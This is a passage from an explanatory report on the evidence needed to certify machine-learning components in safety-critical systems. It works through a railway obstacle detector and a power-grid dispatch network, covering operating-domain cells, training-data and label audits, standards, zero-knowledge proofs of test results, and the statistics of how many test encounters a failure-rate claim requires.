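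But the 28% cannot be compared directly with safe.trAIn's 1%. A driver may fail to avert a collision because the person stepped out 100 metres ahead, too close for any train to stop. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 of 100 people on the track come into view too late, and the driver brakes in time for 28 of the other 30. The driver has averted 28% of the collisions but has failed in only 2 of the 30 avoidable cases, or about 7%. A supplier who compared the detector's 1% with the driver's 72% would be comparing failures to detect with failures to prevent a collision.

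The accident records are also incomplete, because a driver who brakes in time or scares someone away with the horn may leave no report. The researchers therefore had to make assumptions about successful reactions, and they call for more data and rigorous validation of these assumptions.

Thomas and Conrad conclude that engineers should reconsider using the driver as a reference. They also mention a simpler approach that assumes a human error rate of one in 1,000 per hour and leads to comparatively strict targets. Estimates of human performance can therefore support very different requirements, depending on what the analyst counts as an error.

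The low figure is useful when an assessor compares whole trains, including their braking and horns, to see whether a driverless train or a driven one hits fewer of the same obstacles. But it is a poor reason to accept more missed detections where the train could have stopped. At night, a detector that only matched the driver would recognise a person at less than 60 metres, while a sensor that works in the dark might recognise one from much farther away.

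Two documents could make such comparisons more consistent. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) proposes a preliminary measure for obstacle detection that would apply to both drivers and machines and help predict accidents in a given operating domain. DIN SPEC 91516, from the German standards body DIN (2025), covers human performance as a basis for specifying AI in automatic train operation. Tagiew and Balaji hope their measurements will help turn it into a full standard.

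### Dividing the operating domain into cells

A failure rate applies only to the conditions behind it. In Germany, DIN DKE SPEC 99004 deals with specifying the operating domain for rail.

In the AutomatedTrain project, for example, the operating domain excludes passengers and level crossings as well as speeds above 40 km/h, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland. The project also left collisions with other trains out of the detector's task because the train control system, ETCS, prevents them. Any claim about this detector therefore depends on ETCS working in a particular mode, and an assessor should check that the claim includes this condition.

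Even within a well-defined domain, an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 95% of encounters with people occur in clear air, where the detector misses 0.5%, and 5% occur in fog, where it misses 10.5% (invented figures). The overall PFD is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1%, which meets the target even though the detector misses more than one person in ten in fog.

Thomas and Conrad describe a remedy from Schleiss and colleagues, who proposed in 2022 dividing the domain into many small cells, or "micro operational design domains". One cell might be a straight track at dusk in light rain, at 80 to 120 km/h. The developer states the required behaviour for each cell, checks that the training data represent it, and tests the detector there. This restores part of the link between requirements and tests, which engineers lose when they specify a task through training data.

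The number of cells grows quickly. Four levels of light, five kinds of weather, four speed bands and five track layouts give 400 cells, and distinguishing six kinds of obstacle raises this to 2,400. Every cell needs its own evidence. If the developer merges cells to save effort, averaging may again hide weak results. *Insights from Railway Professionals* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2025) cites this "state explosion" as an objection to operating domains in rail.

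They prefer an operational domain model, which lists the hazards that any train can expect in a given area, whatever its equipment. They interviewed drivers and other railway staff to learn about such hazards, asking, among other things, about the strangest object they had seen on a track. The interviews are useful because a developer can only define cells for conditions that somebody has thought of. An assessor could check the supplier's operating domain for gaps against the list of hazards.

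A railway can also reduce the behaviour that has to be shown by approving one route at a time. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) argues for this because the track, stations and signals on a line stay in the same place, and human drivers also have to learn each route before they drive it. If a line has no tunnels, for example, the evidence doesn't have to cover them. However, evidence from one route may not support approval on the next.

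Testing methods are still under development. A project involving the German Aerospace Center's (DLR's) *ATO application scenarios* runs until April 2027 and aims to produce a practical method for testing automated trains in defined scenarios. DLR does not expect the project to deliver finished test cases for a complete operating domain.

### A claim for the generator network

For the neural network that proposes generator outputs, an engineer can write most of the claim as a set of inequalities. Let d be the load at every point of the grid and D the set of all loads that the network must handle. For every d in D, the proposed outputs must lead to a state in which:

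- pᵢ,min ≤ pᵢ(d) ≤ pᵢ,max for the output p of every generator i;
- |fₗ(d)| ≤ Fₗ for the flow f on every line l, where F is the line's rating;
- Vₖ,min ≤ Vₖ(d) ≤ Vₖ,max for the voltage V at every point k of the grid.

The claim must also name the generator that makes up any difference between the proposed outputs and the load plus losses, because that generator has to stay within its limits too.

In the earlier two-town example, the line from A to B can carry 200 MW. Suppose the generator at B can produce at most 160 MW and supplies whatever A does not, and the load at B varies between 250 and 350 MW. At a load of 300 MW, a proposal of 185 MW from A leaves 115 MW for B, which is within the limits but costs more than necessary. At 350 MW, the same proposal would require 165 MW from B, more than its generator can produce. Any proposal from 140 to 200 MW is acceptable at 300 MW, but at 350 MW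 the network's output must be between 190 and 200 MW. Above 360 MW, no proposal can meet the limits, so D must exclude such loads and the operator needs another procedure for them.

The claim contains no acceptable failure rate because it covers every load in D. A single load that leads to an overload refutes it, however rare that load is. Tests can find such a load, but the supplier needs a mathematical proof to show that none exists. If a proof is not feasible, the supplier can instead state a failure rate and a confidence level, as for the detector.

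Cost needs a separate claim, because a network could respect every limit by always proposing expensive outputs, or save money by overloading a line. The supplier might claim that over a year the proposals cost on average at most 1% more than the cheapest permitted solution (an invented figure). An average is reasonable for cost because savings in one hour can offset extra costs in another. It is not reasonable for line limits, because cooler weather later does not repair a line that has overheated. The cost calculation should leave out proposals that break a limit, since they can look cheaper than the best permitted solution.

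Both claims are easier to write than the detector's because loads, limits and costs are already numbers. No formula defines a person in an image, so the detector's supplier has to rely on labelled examples and on an argument that those examples represent the people trains will encounter.

The operator still has to decide what D and the list of grid states should include. Each line outage changes the flows, so the claim has to cover each outage separately. A grid with 3,000 lines has 3,000 possible single outages and about 4.5 million pairs. The operator also has to state how far measured loads may differ from actual loads, because a proposal that respects every limit for the measured load could overload a line if a meter reads 20 MW too low.

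## Evidence from the way a model was built

Safety engineers start collecting evidence long before they can test the whole system. They link each requirement to particular lines of code, have colleagues read those lines, and measure how much of the code their tests have run. An assessor can learn a lot about an interlocking from this evidence. The developer of a neural network can also supply extensive documentation, but an assessor can conclude much less from it about how the network will behave.

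### Why the usual software evidence fails

Suppose an interlocking must keep a signal red while a train occupies the track beyond it. A line in the program implements this rule. An assessor can trace the requirement to that line, read it, and find the test that ran it. The assessor can also trace lines back to requirements, because a line that fulfils no requirement may do something nobody intended.

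Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, examined how this procedure applies to software that contains a neural network. They worked with DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, but EN 50716 requires similar evidence on railways. They encountered the traceability problem described earlier, that nobody can say which parameters fulfil the requirement to recognise people.

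Neural networks are difficult to verify by human review. Reviewers normally read the detailed requirements to check that they are accurate and consistent. With a neural network, the trained model takes the place of these requirements, because programmers write the final code from it. A reviewer would have to judge whether millions of parameters were accurate. Tests can replace part of this review, but they don't restore the missing links between requirements and parameters.

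Dmitriev and colleagues also considered treating the parameters as configuration data, as a rail supplier might try under EN 50716. DO-178C allows a manufacturer to load settings from a separate file if it verifies all the behaviour those settings produce. This verification is practical for a small table, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large neural network.

The coverage problem arises because engineers have to show that their tests cover both the requirements and the code. Covering the code is easy but proves almost nothing, and engineers can't show that tests cover requirements that exist only as parameters.

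### One input can run all the code

In ordinary software, different inputs run different lines. A program might contain these two:

- if speed > limit:
- apply the brakes

A test below the speed limit never reaches the second line, and a coverage tool reports the gap. The code for one neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, has no such fork:

- total = w₁ × input₁ + w₂ × input₂
- output = max(0, total)

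If w₁ is 2 and w₂ is −1, the inputs 3 and 1 give an output of 5. This single test runs both lines, so coverage is 100%. The inputs 1 and 3 would give 0, but 100% coverage doesn't require that test. Coverage would also be 100% if the parameters were random numbers.

Large networks repeat the same few operations millions of times. *DeepXplore* (2017) found that ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the code in every neural network it measured. Dmitriev and colleagues cite the same research as finding that a single random input was enough.

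*DeepXplore* instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. The ten inputs never activated more than 34% of the neurons, and at most 1.5% in networks that classify everyday photographs. Low neuron coverage can therefore reveal that a set of tests is very limited, but high coverage may mean little. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) cites research in which aiming for higher neuron coverage led to fewer useful test inputs. Thomas and Conrad find no generally accepted measure of structural coverage for learned components.

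These problems matter less when a failure would do little harm. DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. Dmitriev and colleagues found that a neural network can meet every objective at level D, because the standard drops the objectives for detailed requirements and code coverage at that level. A railway component that could miss a person on the track would need a stricter grade than the equivalent of level D. *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (2022), by the same researchers, uses the design of the surrounding system to reach level C. Thomas and Conrad similarly expect a learned component alone to reach only "basic integrity" or perhaps an initial safety integrity level.

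### Training data for every cell

Since the training data take the place of many detailed requirements, an assessor can examine them instead. The developer first states what the data must contain, using the cells of the operating domain, and then counts what they do contain. For the obstacle detector, part of the count might look like this (all values are invented):

| Cell | Encounters with people | Days of recording |
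|---|---|---|
| Clear day, straight track | 1,900 | 60 |
| Dusk, light rain, straight track | 140 | 9 |
| Fog, straight track | 40 | 1 |
| Fog, curve | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that the training data contains no examples of a person on a foggy curve. The detector may still recognise one, because neural networks can often handle cases that resemble their training data, but the supplier needs other evidence that it does. The 40 encounters in fog are also weak evidence, because they all come from one day, with a narrow range of fog and perhaps only two or three different people. A full row is less informative than an empty one, because a detector can be trained on examples of a condition and still not learn to handle it.

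The assessor should also check how the developer separated training data from test data. If pictures from the same train journey are in both sets, the detector may pass the test by recognising scenes from the training data.

Developers often fill gaps in their data with synthetic pictures, made by simulation or by altering real ones. These help only if the detector responds to them as it does to real ones. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) propose checking whether a network scores about equally well on both kinds, and whether its neurons respond to them similarly. They include the second check because the first depends heavily on which pictures the developer compares. But developers need synthetic pictures most where real ones are scarce, so they may have no real picture of a curved track in fog to compare with the simulated one.

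### Labels and the errors they hide

A label is the desired output for a training example, such as the outline of a person. People draw many of these outlines by hand. If one person marks only the metal rails as "track" and another includes the sleepers and ballast, the network learns a mixture of both. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore ask for a written labelling guide, a test of whether the staff know it, and a human check of a fixed share of the labels. They also suggest training one network on accurate labels and another on deliberately damaged ones. Comparing the two shows how much labelling errors matter, if both networks have the same design and training setup as the one in the train.

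Scattered labelling mistakes do limited damage, because neural networks can learn despite many random errors. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, and they can also go undetected in testing. Suppose a test set contains 100 people on the track, and the labelling staff overlooked 10 who wore dark clothing at dusk. A detector trained on similar labels misses the same 10 and finds 89 of the other 90. The measured miss rate is about 1%, but the true rate is 11%. An assessor who independently relabels a sample might notice this, but rerunning the supplier's test would reproduce the 1%.

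Labels for the generator network are easier to check. Each one is a set of generator outputs that a conventional program calculated, so an auditor can recalculate the line flows and the cost. As with the detector, correct labels show that the network had good examples to learn from, but its proposals may still be wrong.

### Training records

A complete training record identifies the data, the code, the settings and the resulting parameter file. An assessor can use it to establish which data produced the approved version, and perhaps to repeat the training. Dmitriev and colleagues found that neural networks can meet aviation's version control requirements at every level, because those requirements do not depend on how the software works.

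The record should also include training curves, which plot the network's error on its training examples and on examples kept out of training. If the error keeps falling on the training examples but rises on the others, the network is memorising. Curves that fall together are a good sign, but they plot averages, so they can hide rare failures.

For the German project safe.trAIn, the company bridgefield built a platform that automates some of this record-keeping. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* (Engel and Ortmeier, 2025) describes how developers upload a model, which the platform tests with standard data and metrics before issuing a digitally signed report. The signature protects the report from later changes, but somebody still has to judge whether the test scenes were suitable.

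### Explanation methods

Explanation methods are used to find out what a network's output depends on. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. According to Zeller's keynote on safe.trAIn, the project used such maps to measure how much of a track-detection network's "attention" fell on the track. If a network relies on the gravel beside the track, it may fail where the track crosses a road.

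Another method tests whether a network has learned a concept that people understand, such as "human on the rails", and how much that concept affects its output. In safe.trAIn, the concepts "vehicle" and "human" received identical scores for the class "obstacle". The project interpreted this as a sign that the network was using context common to both. This is a useful warning, because a network that depends on the usual surroundings of an obstacle might miss one in an unusual place.

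Such results can show that a network gives correct answers for bad reasons, which a test score cannot, but they don't measure how often the network is wrong. The keynote also notes that there are no clear guidelines for interpreting the concept scores or setting a pass mark, and that a full explanation from camera to decision is not feasible. Thomas and Conrad hope to use explanation methods to link requirements for individual cells to parts of the network, which would partly restore traceability, but this is still a proposal.

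### The safe.trAIn safety argument

The safe.trAIn project combined these kinds of evidence in an argument for a driverless regional train. The argument rests on five "pillars": suitable development processes, redundancy between different sensors and algorithms, an understanding of why the system produces its outputs, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in service. The project expects strength in one pillar to compensate for weakness in another. It gives no formula, so an assessor has to judge, for instance, how much monitoring would make up for a lack of tests in fog.

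Within the process pillar, the project listed 22 "AI safety concerns", which are properties of AI that can make a system less safe. They range from an inadequate description of the operating domain to changes in the data after the train enters service. Schnitzer and colleagues break each concern into narrower goals and write a requirement for each goal that the developer can either pass or fail. They demonstrate the method on a component that marks the track in a camera picture:

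| Concern | Narrower goal | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | A sound labelling process | Labelling staff pass a test on the guide |
| Problems with synthetic data | Similar performance on real and synthetic pictures | The scores differ by no more than a set amount |
| Lack of robustness | Good performance in every difficult condition of the operating domain | The score reaches a set minimum for each condition |

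To test robustness, the developer alters real pictures to imitate each difficult condition, such as sensor noise, poor light, bad weather or dirt on the lens. The developer then runs the component on the altered pictures and compares its score with the minimum. Schnitzer and colleagues give no values for the minimum scores or permitted differences, leaving these to a team of safety, AI and railway experts.

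The argument excludes deliberate attacks on the camera picture because the project's risk analysis rated their likelihood as negligible. A security auditor might well disagree, since the TSA directives and NIS2 exist because attackers target railways. The exclusion is at least explicit, so an assessor can challenge it.

### Which concerns remained open

In the project's results paper, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report that suitable methods exist for most of the concerns. The project also built and assessed an example safety case of limited scope. But it could not demonstrate that it had dealt with four concerns:

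- **Synthetic data.** Researchers can measure differences between real and synthetic pictures, but Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that shows convincingly that the gap is harmless.
- **Corner cases.** A developer would need a way to find the rare and difficult situations in the operating domain before testing the detector on them.
- **Uncertainty.** The project did not address how to show that the developer has sufficiently reduced the different kinds of uncertainty in the model's output.
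- **Data drift.** Methods exist for noticing that conditions in service have moved away from the training data, but the project had not applied them to its train.

These gaps are serious for the fog example. Fog on a curve is a corner case, the developer would probably have to simulate it, and the detector might be very uncertain in those conditions.

The project dismissed a related concern, that the obstacles might change, on the grounds that humans will not evolve during the life of a train. That is true of human bodies, but trains run for more than 30 years, and in that time people may bring new types of vehicle onto level crossings.

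DIN's September 2025 final report on its part of the project describes the results as a foundation for standardisation. The partners wrote two project-specific standards, but DIN still found no concrete standards or established development processes for AI-based perception.

### Are machine learning metrics evidence?

In a keynote, Zeller puts a safety requirement next to a set of machine learning metrics and asks, "Is this really 'evidence'? For what?" Many of the project's metrics do not measure the rate of missed obstacles, for which the target is 1%.

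The component that marks the track is a good example. Its score is the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels marked as track in both the output and the label / pixels marked as track in either

A perfect output scores 1. Suppose a camera's view of straight, level track starts 20 metres ahead. Track looks narrower and flatter with distance, so the share of track pixels beyond a distance of d metres is (20/d)², or 1% at 200 metres. A component that marked all the track up to 200 metres and none beyond would score 0.99, but a train at 120 km/h needs about 556 metres to stop.

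The score is still evidence that the component marks nearby track accurately. To use it in an argument about missed people, the supplier has to explain how errors in marking the track lead to missed obstacles, and should probably report the score separately for each distance. Schnitzer and colleagues write that dealing with all the concerns mainly increases confidence in the rest of the safety case, and does not give an estimate of the probability of harm.

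Such evidence is probably still worth collecting, because tests can cover only a small part of what a train will encounter, and a developer who has checked the labels and the data is less likely to have missed a systematic weakness. However, a developer can't tell from a list of known concerns whether the list is complete. Zeller and Schnitzer cite an earlier safety case for a car's pedestrian detector. The safety case became huge even though the detector's operating domain was very restricted, and they doubt that it is complete.

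### Standards for cars and aircraft

Road vehicles have a published specification for this kind of argument, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). It covers the whole life of an AI system, including data, design, testing and the evidence for a safety argument. But it does not cover the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that it also sets no specific AI safety requirements, so a manufacturer that follows it must still choose its own pass marks.

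ISO has listed the specification as due for revision since February 2026. In March it abandoned a proposed second part with general requirements. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists a project on applying the specification that began in June. A railway could use the specification as a checklist, but it would be harder to defend as a code of practice under Regulation 402/2013 because it comes from outside the railway sector.

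In European aviation, the corresponding idea is "learning assurance", the planned steps a developer takes to find and correct errors in the data and the training, so that it can justify confidence in the result. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, managed a two-year research project to identify concrete ways of demonstrating it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that has not undergone peer review, uses a W-shaped process in which developers verify the trained model, then verify it again after converting it for the aircraft's computer. The second check would make sense for trains too, since a converted model may produce slightly different outputs.

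The aviation standard, ED-324, is not finished. EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment, is developing it with the engineering organisation SAE. They originally planned to publish it at the end of 2024. In August 2025, SAE International (2025) gave June 2026 as the target, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists it as under development. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, lists a draft due on December 31, 2026.

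### When the supplier keeps the data and the model

Suppliers often treat a learned component's training data and parameters as trade secrets. An auditor who receives only a summary of test results can check whether the summary is consistent and whether the test matches the claim. The auditor must then rely largely on the supplier's word that the component behaves as described.

Access to the running component is much more valuable, because the auditor can feed it new scenes, record the outputs and measure how often it fails without seeing its parameters. The auditor should choose the scenes and keep them secret until the test so that the supplier can't train on them. But without the training data, the auditor can't count the training examples in each cell, look for systematic labelling errors, or rule out that the training set contained scenes similar to the test scenes.

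Secrecy is less of an obstacle for the generator network, because the auditor can calculate the line flows for any proposal without seeing the network's parameters. But a mathematical proof that covers all loads would require the parameters.

The simplest solution is often for an independent assessor to sign a confidentiality agreement and examine the data at the supplier's office. If the supplier refuses even that, the assessor can narrow the conclusion and report the refusal.

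### Proving a test result without revealing the model

Zero-knowledge proofs offer another way to check a test result while the parameters stay secret. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) combines many proofs of single outputs into a proof of a model's accuracy. Using the safeguards that Scaramuzza and colleagues describe, a test of the obstacle detector could work like this:

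1. The supplier rewrites the network as a long series of additions and multiplications, with lookup tables for other operations. Written compactly, C(x, w) = y, where x is the picture, w the secret parameters and y the output.
2. It gives the auditor a hash of this converted model, which commits it to one version.
3. The auditor then reveals the test pictures.
4. For each picture, the supplier calculates the output and a proof that the committed model produced it.
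5. The auditor checks the proofs, compares the outputs with the correct answers, and counts the errors.

The order matters because if the supplier saw the pictures before step 2, it could train a model to pass this particular test, and all the proofs would still be valid.

At the end, the auditor knows that one fixed model made, say, 12 errors on 1,000 pictures, and that the supplier did not invent the outputs. The auditor still has to establish that the pictures represent the operating domain and are labelled correctly. Scaramuzza and colleagues write that the method moves trust elsewhere instead of removing the need for it. Some proof systems, for example, depend on secret numbers from an initial setup, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs.

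A valid proof also doesn't show which model the train is running. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap". To close it, the railway needs a separate check on board, such as secure hardware that reports the hash of the loaded model. Even then, the proof applies to the converted model, whose numbers can differ from the original's by up to 0.1%. If the detector reports a person when its score exceeds 0.5, a score of 0.5004 could fall to 0.4999, and the detector would miss the person. The auditor can ask how many test results lie that close to the threshold.

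The time needed to compute proofs limits where the method is practical. In experiments by Scaramuzza and colleagues, one proof for an image network with 3.5 million parameters took about 7.8 seconds on a desktop computer. At that rate, proving the outputs for a test of 10,000 pictures would take about 22 hours, which is acceptable for an audit, but proving one hour of outputs on a train that processes ten pictures a second would take 78 hours. The generator network produces only one proposal every five minutes, and a small network for tabular data needed less than a second per proof. An operator might therefore be able to attach a proof to every proposal, although the control room would still have to check the line flows.

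## Evidence from tests: how many and on what data

The supplier of the obstacle detector claims, with 95% confidence, that the detector misses at most 1 in 100 people on the track. A test can establish this, though training records can't, if it contains enough separate encounters and they resemble the ones that trains will have in service. A short calculation gives the number of encounters needed, but it is harder to judge whether they resemble those in service.

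### How many encounters the claim needs

Suppose the detector's true miss rate is p, and the result of one encounter has no influence on the next. The chance of n encounters without a miss is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

A detector that misses exactly 1% has a 37% chance of getting through 100 encounters without a miss, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence. The supplier needs a test that such a detector would pass at most 5% of the time:

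0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The detector must therefore handle 299 encounters without a miss. For other small target miss rates p, the number of encounters needed is roughly 3/p, so a target of 0.1% needs about 3,000.

A single unlucky miss fails this test. The supplier can plan a longer test that allows one miss, for which the condition becomes

(1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

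With p = 1%, this requires 473 encounters. All the tests in this table support the same claim, but they differ in how often a good detector passes:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

A detector that misses 0.5% of cases has half the miss rate the claim allows, but it fails the shortest test more than three times out of four. To have a good chance of passing, the supplier needs either a detector with a miss rate far below the claimed limit or a long test.

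The supplier also has to choose the test in advance. If it plans 299 encounters but extends the test to 473 after one miss, a detector that misses 1% of the time has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. An auditor should therefore ask for a test plan dated before the first result.

### When every cell must pass

An average can hide poor performance in fog, so the supplier may have to support the claim separately for each combination of operating conditions. Three levels of light, three kinds of weather, two speed bands and two track layouts give 36 combinations. At 299 encounters each, the test needs 10,764 encounters.

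The confidence level needs no further correction, because a detector that is too weak in even one cell has at most a 5% chance of passing in that cell, and so at most a 5% chance of passing the whole test. But good detectors can fail too. If the true miss rate is 0.1% in every cell, the chance of passing all 36 without a miss is about 1 in 48,000. Allowing two misses per cell raises that chance to 39%, but the test then needs 22,608 encounters.

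Normal service can't supply this many encounters. The fleet of 200 trains in the earlier example encounters 100 obstacles a year, so 299 encounters would take three years and 10,764 would take more than a century. The supplier has to stage or simulate most encounters.

### Failures too rare to test for

Some requirements are far stricter than 1 in 100. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it runs for t hours without failure is e^(−λt). To support a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours at 95% confidence, e^(−λt) must fall to 0.05, which takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. One train running day and night would take about 342,000 years to accumulate those hours. The fleet of 200, at 5,000 hours per train a year, would take 3,000 years.

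Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, set out why nobody can escape this limit easily. Their examples include a processor for urban trains with a required failure probability below one in a trillion per hour. They ask how much an observer can learn from failure-free operation without any prior belief about the system. After t hours without a failure, the observer should expect even odds of another t hours without one. Even odds of lasting a further billion hours therefore require a billion hours of testing. (The 3 billion above is higher because it demands 95% confidence in the failure rate.)

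Fixing the faults that testing finds improves reliability more and more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system in which nearly twelve times as much testing increased the estimated time between failures less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest cause failures so rarely that fixing each one achieves little. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures gives confidence that it didn't.

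Evidence other than tests gives limited help. If a supplier's development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product falls short. That is useful support for a modest claim, but adds little to a claim that the chance of failure is one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini accept that several kinds of evidence together support a stronger claim than any one of them alone, but say the gain is smaller than the several orders of magnitude required.

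Later writers often cited the paper for a fixed limit, such as a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject this reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. The claims a test can support depend on the system, the available evidence and the budget. Strigini (2025) notes in workshop slides that an outlandish claim may have a more modest version that somebody could prove. The detector's 1% is modest in this sense, since a few hundred good encounters would support it.

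### Starting from prior confidence

Most engineers who test a detector already have some reason to think it works. Bayesian inference combines that prior confidence with the test results, but it normally requires a full probability distribution over all possible miss rates, which few people could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, asks for much less. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe the basic version:

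1. The assessor states a required bound b, such as a miss rate of 1%.
2. The assessor also states a stricter engineering goal ε, such as 0.1%, and a prior confidence θ that the detector meets it.
3. The method considers every distribution consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence.

After n encounters without a miss, the worst distribution puts all the belief in success at ε and all the doubt just above b. The final confidence is then

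θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With 90% prior confidence in the 0.1% goal, 83 encounters without a miss are enough for 95% confidence in the 1% bound. With 50% prior confidence, the supplier needs 326, more than the 299 from the simple calculation. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes the same point about self-driving cars, that high initial confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible level.

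This only partly answers the argument of 1993. Suppose the bound is one failure in a billion hours, the goal is one in ten billion, and the assessor is already 90% confident in the goal. The same formula still requires about 830 million failure-free hours, or 95,000 years of one train. At 95% prior confidence it requires no test at all, because the assessor already believes the claim. The argument therefore depends on justifying θ, the prior confidence. Checks of the training data and labels might support it, but there is no accepted way to turn them into a percentage, and the supplier benefits from a high one.

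### Why pictures inflate the count

All these calculations assume independent encounters. Pictures of the same encounter are not independent, because if a camera takes ten pictures a second and the detector misses a person in one, it will probably miss the same person in the next. A supplier might still count pictures instead of encounters, since the camera produces thousands of pictures in an afternoon.

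Statisticians have a standard correction for this. Suppose each encounter contributes m pictures, and the results for any two of them have correlation ρ. Correlation makes the variance of their average 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent pictures, so N pictures in total are worth only

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

In an invented example, a detector is tested on 10,000 pictures from 50 encounters, 200 from each, with a correlation of 0.9 between pictures from the same encounter. The divisor is 1 + 199 × 0.9 = 180.1, so the pictures are equivalent to about 56 independent trials. If the detector made no mistakes, the supplier might claim a miss rate below 0.03%, but 56 trials only support a claim that it is below about 5.2%. A camera that took twice as many pictures per second would double the total to 20,000, but they would still be equivalent to about 56 independent trials.

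Counting encounters is usually simpler and avoids confusing a miss rate per picture with one per person. But encounters can be correlated as well. If a supplier stages 300 encounters over ten days, 30 a day, and results from the same day have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as 77 independent encounters. The light, the dummies and the dirt on the lens hardly change within a day, so spreading the same number of encounters over more days and places makes the test stronger.

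Salako and Zhao extend conservative Bayesian inference to an assessor who suspects, but isn't sure, that test outcomes depend on one another. They find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, but that in some cases a test without failures gives less confidence than one with a few. If failures come in clusters, a test without failures may only have missed the clusters, while a few isolated failures suggest that failures don't cluster. An assessor with too little initial confidence can become less confident as successful tests accumulate, and Salako and Zhao consider operational testing futile in that case.

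### A metro detector that found 58 of 60

The Russian news site Profile.ru reports that a detector for driverless metro trains recognised a real person on the track at 55.5 metres in "practically 100%" of cases. That percentage comes from 58 detections in 60 frames. The detector uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and compares the result with a mathematical model of an empty tunnel. Machine learning only refines the decision in difficult cases, so the detector is partly a learned component.

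The detector missed in 2 of 60 frames, or 3.3%. Even if the frames were independent, a detector with a true miss rate of about 10% would have a 5% chance of two or fewer misses, so the test shows with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is at most about 10%. The frames are probably not independent. Profile.ru doesn't give the number of encounters, and if all 60 frames came from one person standing in one place, the test amounts to a single success, which is compatible with almost any miss rate.

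The distance matters too. With the braking rate assumed earlier, a train can stop within 55.5 metres only from about 38 km/h or less.

The developers also cut false emergency stops from 10.3 to 1.8 per kilometre. At the lower rate, a train travelling at 40 km/h would still make an unnecessary emergency stop about every 50 seconds. Developers can reduce false alarms by accepting more misses, or the reverse, so a useful report would give both figures for the same version and settings, with the number of encounters and the distance travelled.

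### What the test data must contain

Test data must be independent of the training data, so the supplier should separate the two sets by place and day, not only by journey.

Repeated use also weakens a test set. Suppose a supplier trains 20 versions of the detector, each with a true miss rate of 1%, and tests them all on the same 299 encounters. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one version passed would be about 64%. Sharing a test set makes the results related, which lowers the chance, but a supplier who submits only the best-scoring version still overstates its quality. The auditor should ask how many versions the supplier tested, or hold back a set of encounters that the supplier can use only once.

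The test data must also represent service conditions. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody could yet convert it into a figure for a different environment. A result from a dry test track with dummies in orange jackets is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform on a wet branch line with children in dark coats. To support a claim about the whole line, the test should contain encounters in the same proportions as service, or the analyst must weight each cell's miss rate by its share of service encounters, as in the earlier fog example. Weighting is often better because it lets the supplier test rare conditions more heavily. If 5% of encounters occur in fog, a proportional test with 299 encounters contains about 15 in fog. A detector that misses one person in ten in fog has a 21% chance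 of finding all 15.

Some cases, such as a person lying across the rails or a wheelchair stuck at a crossing, are too rare to turn up even in a large random sample. The supplier has to stage them, and can use incident records and the kind of staff interviews described earlier to choose which ones.

### What simulation can add

A simulator can produce 10,000 encounters with people on a foggy track overnight, varying their distance and clothing, and can include children without endangering anyone. It also records exactly where each person is, so nobody has to label the images. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. The doubt is then about whether the test equipment and the program that checks each result work correctly.

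For the detector, the main doubt is whether simulated images represent real ones well enough. Suppose it detects every person in 10,000 independent simulated encounters, which supports a miss rate below 0.03% in simulated fog. To check whether this result applies to real fog, the supplier stages 20 encounters in real fog and simulates the same scenes. The detector succeeds in both versions every time. These 20 agreements support only the claim that simulation and reality disagree in at most about 14% of cases. The supplier can lower this limit only by staging more encounters in real fog.

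Simulation is better at finding weaknesses than at proving their absence. If a detector repeatedly misses simulated people crouching beside a signal post, engineers can stage that scene on a real track. A miss there is good evidence of a fault, even if the simulation was unrealistic. Developers can also use simulation to compare two versions of a detector on identical scenes before they spend money on field tests.

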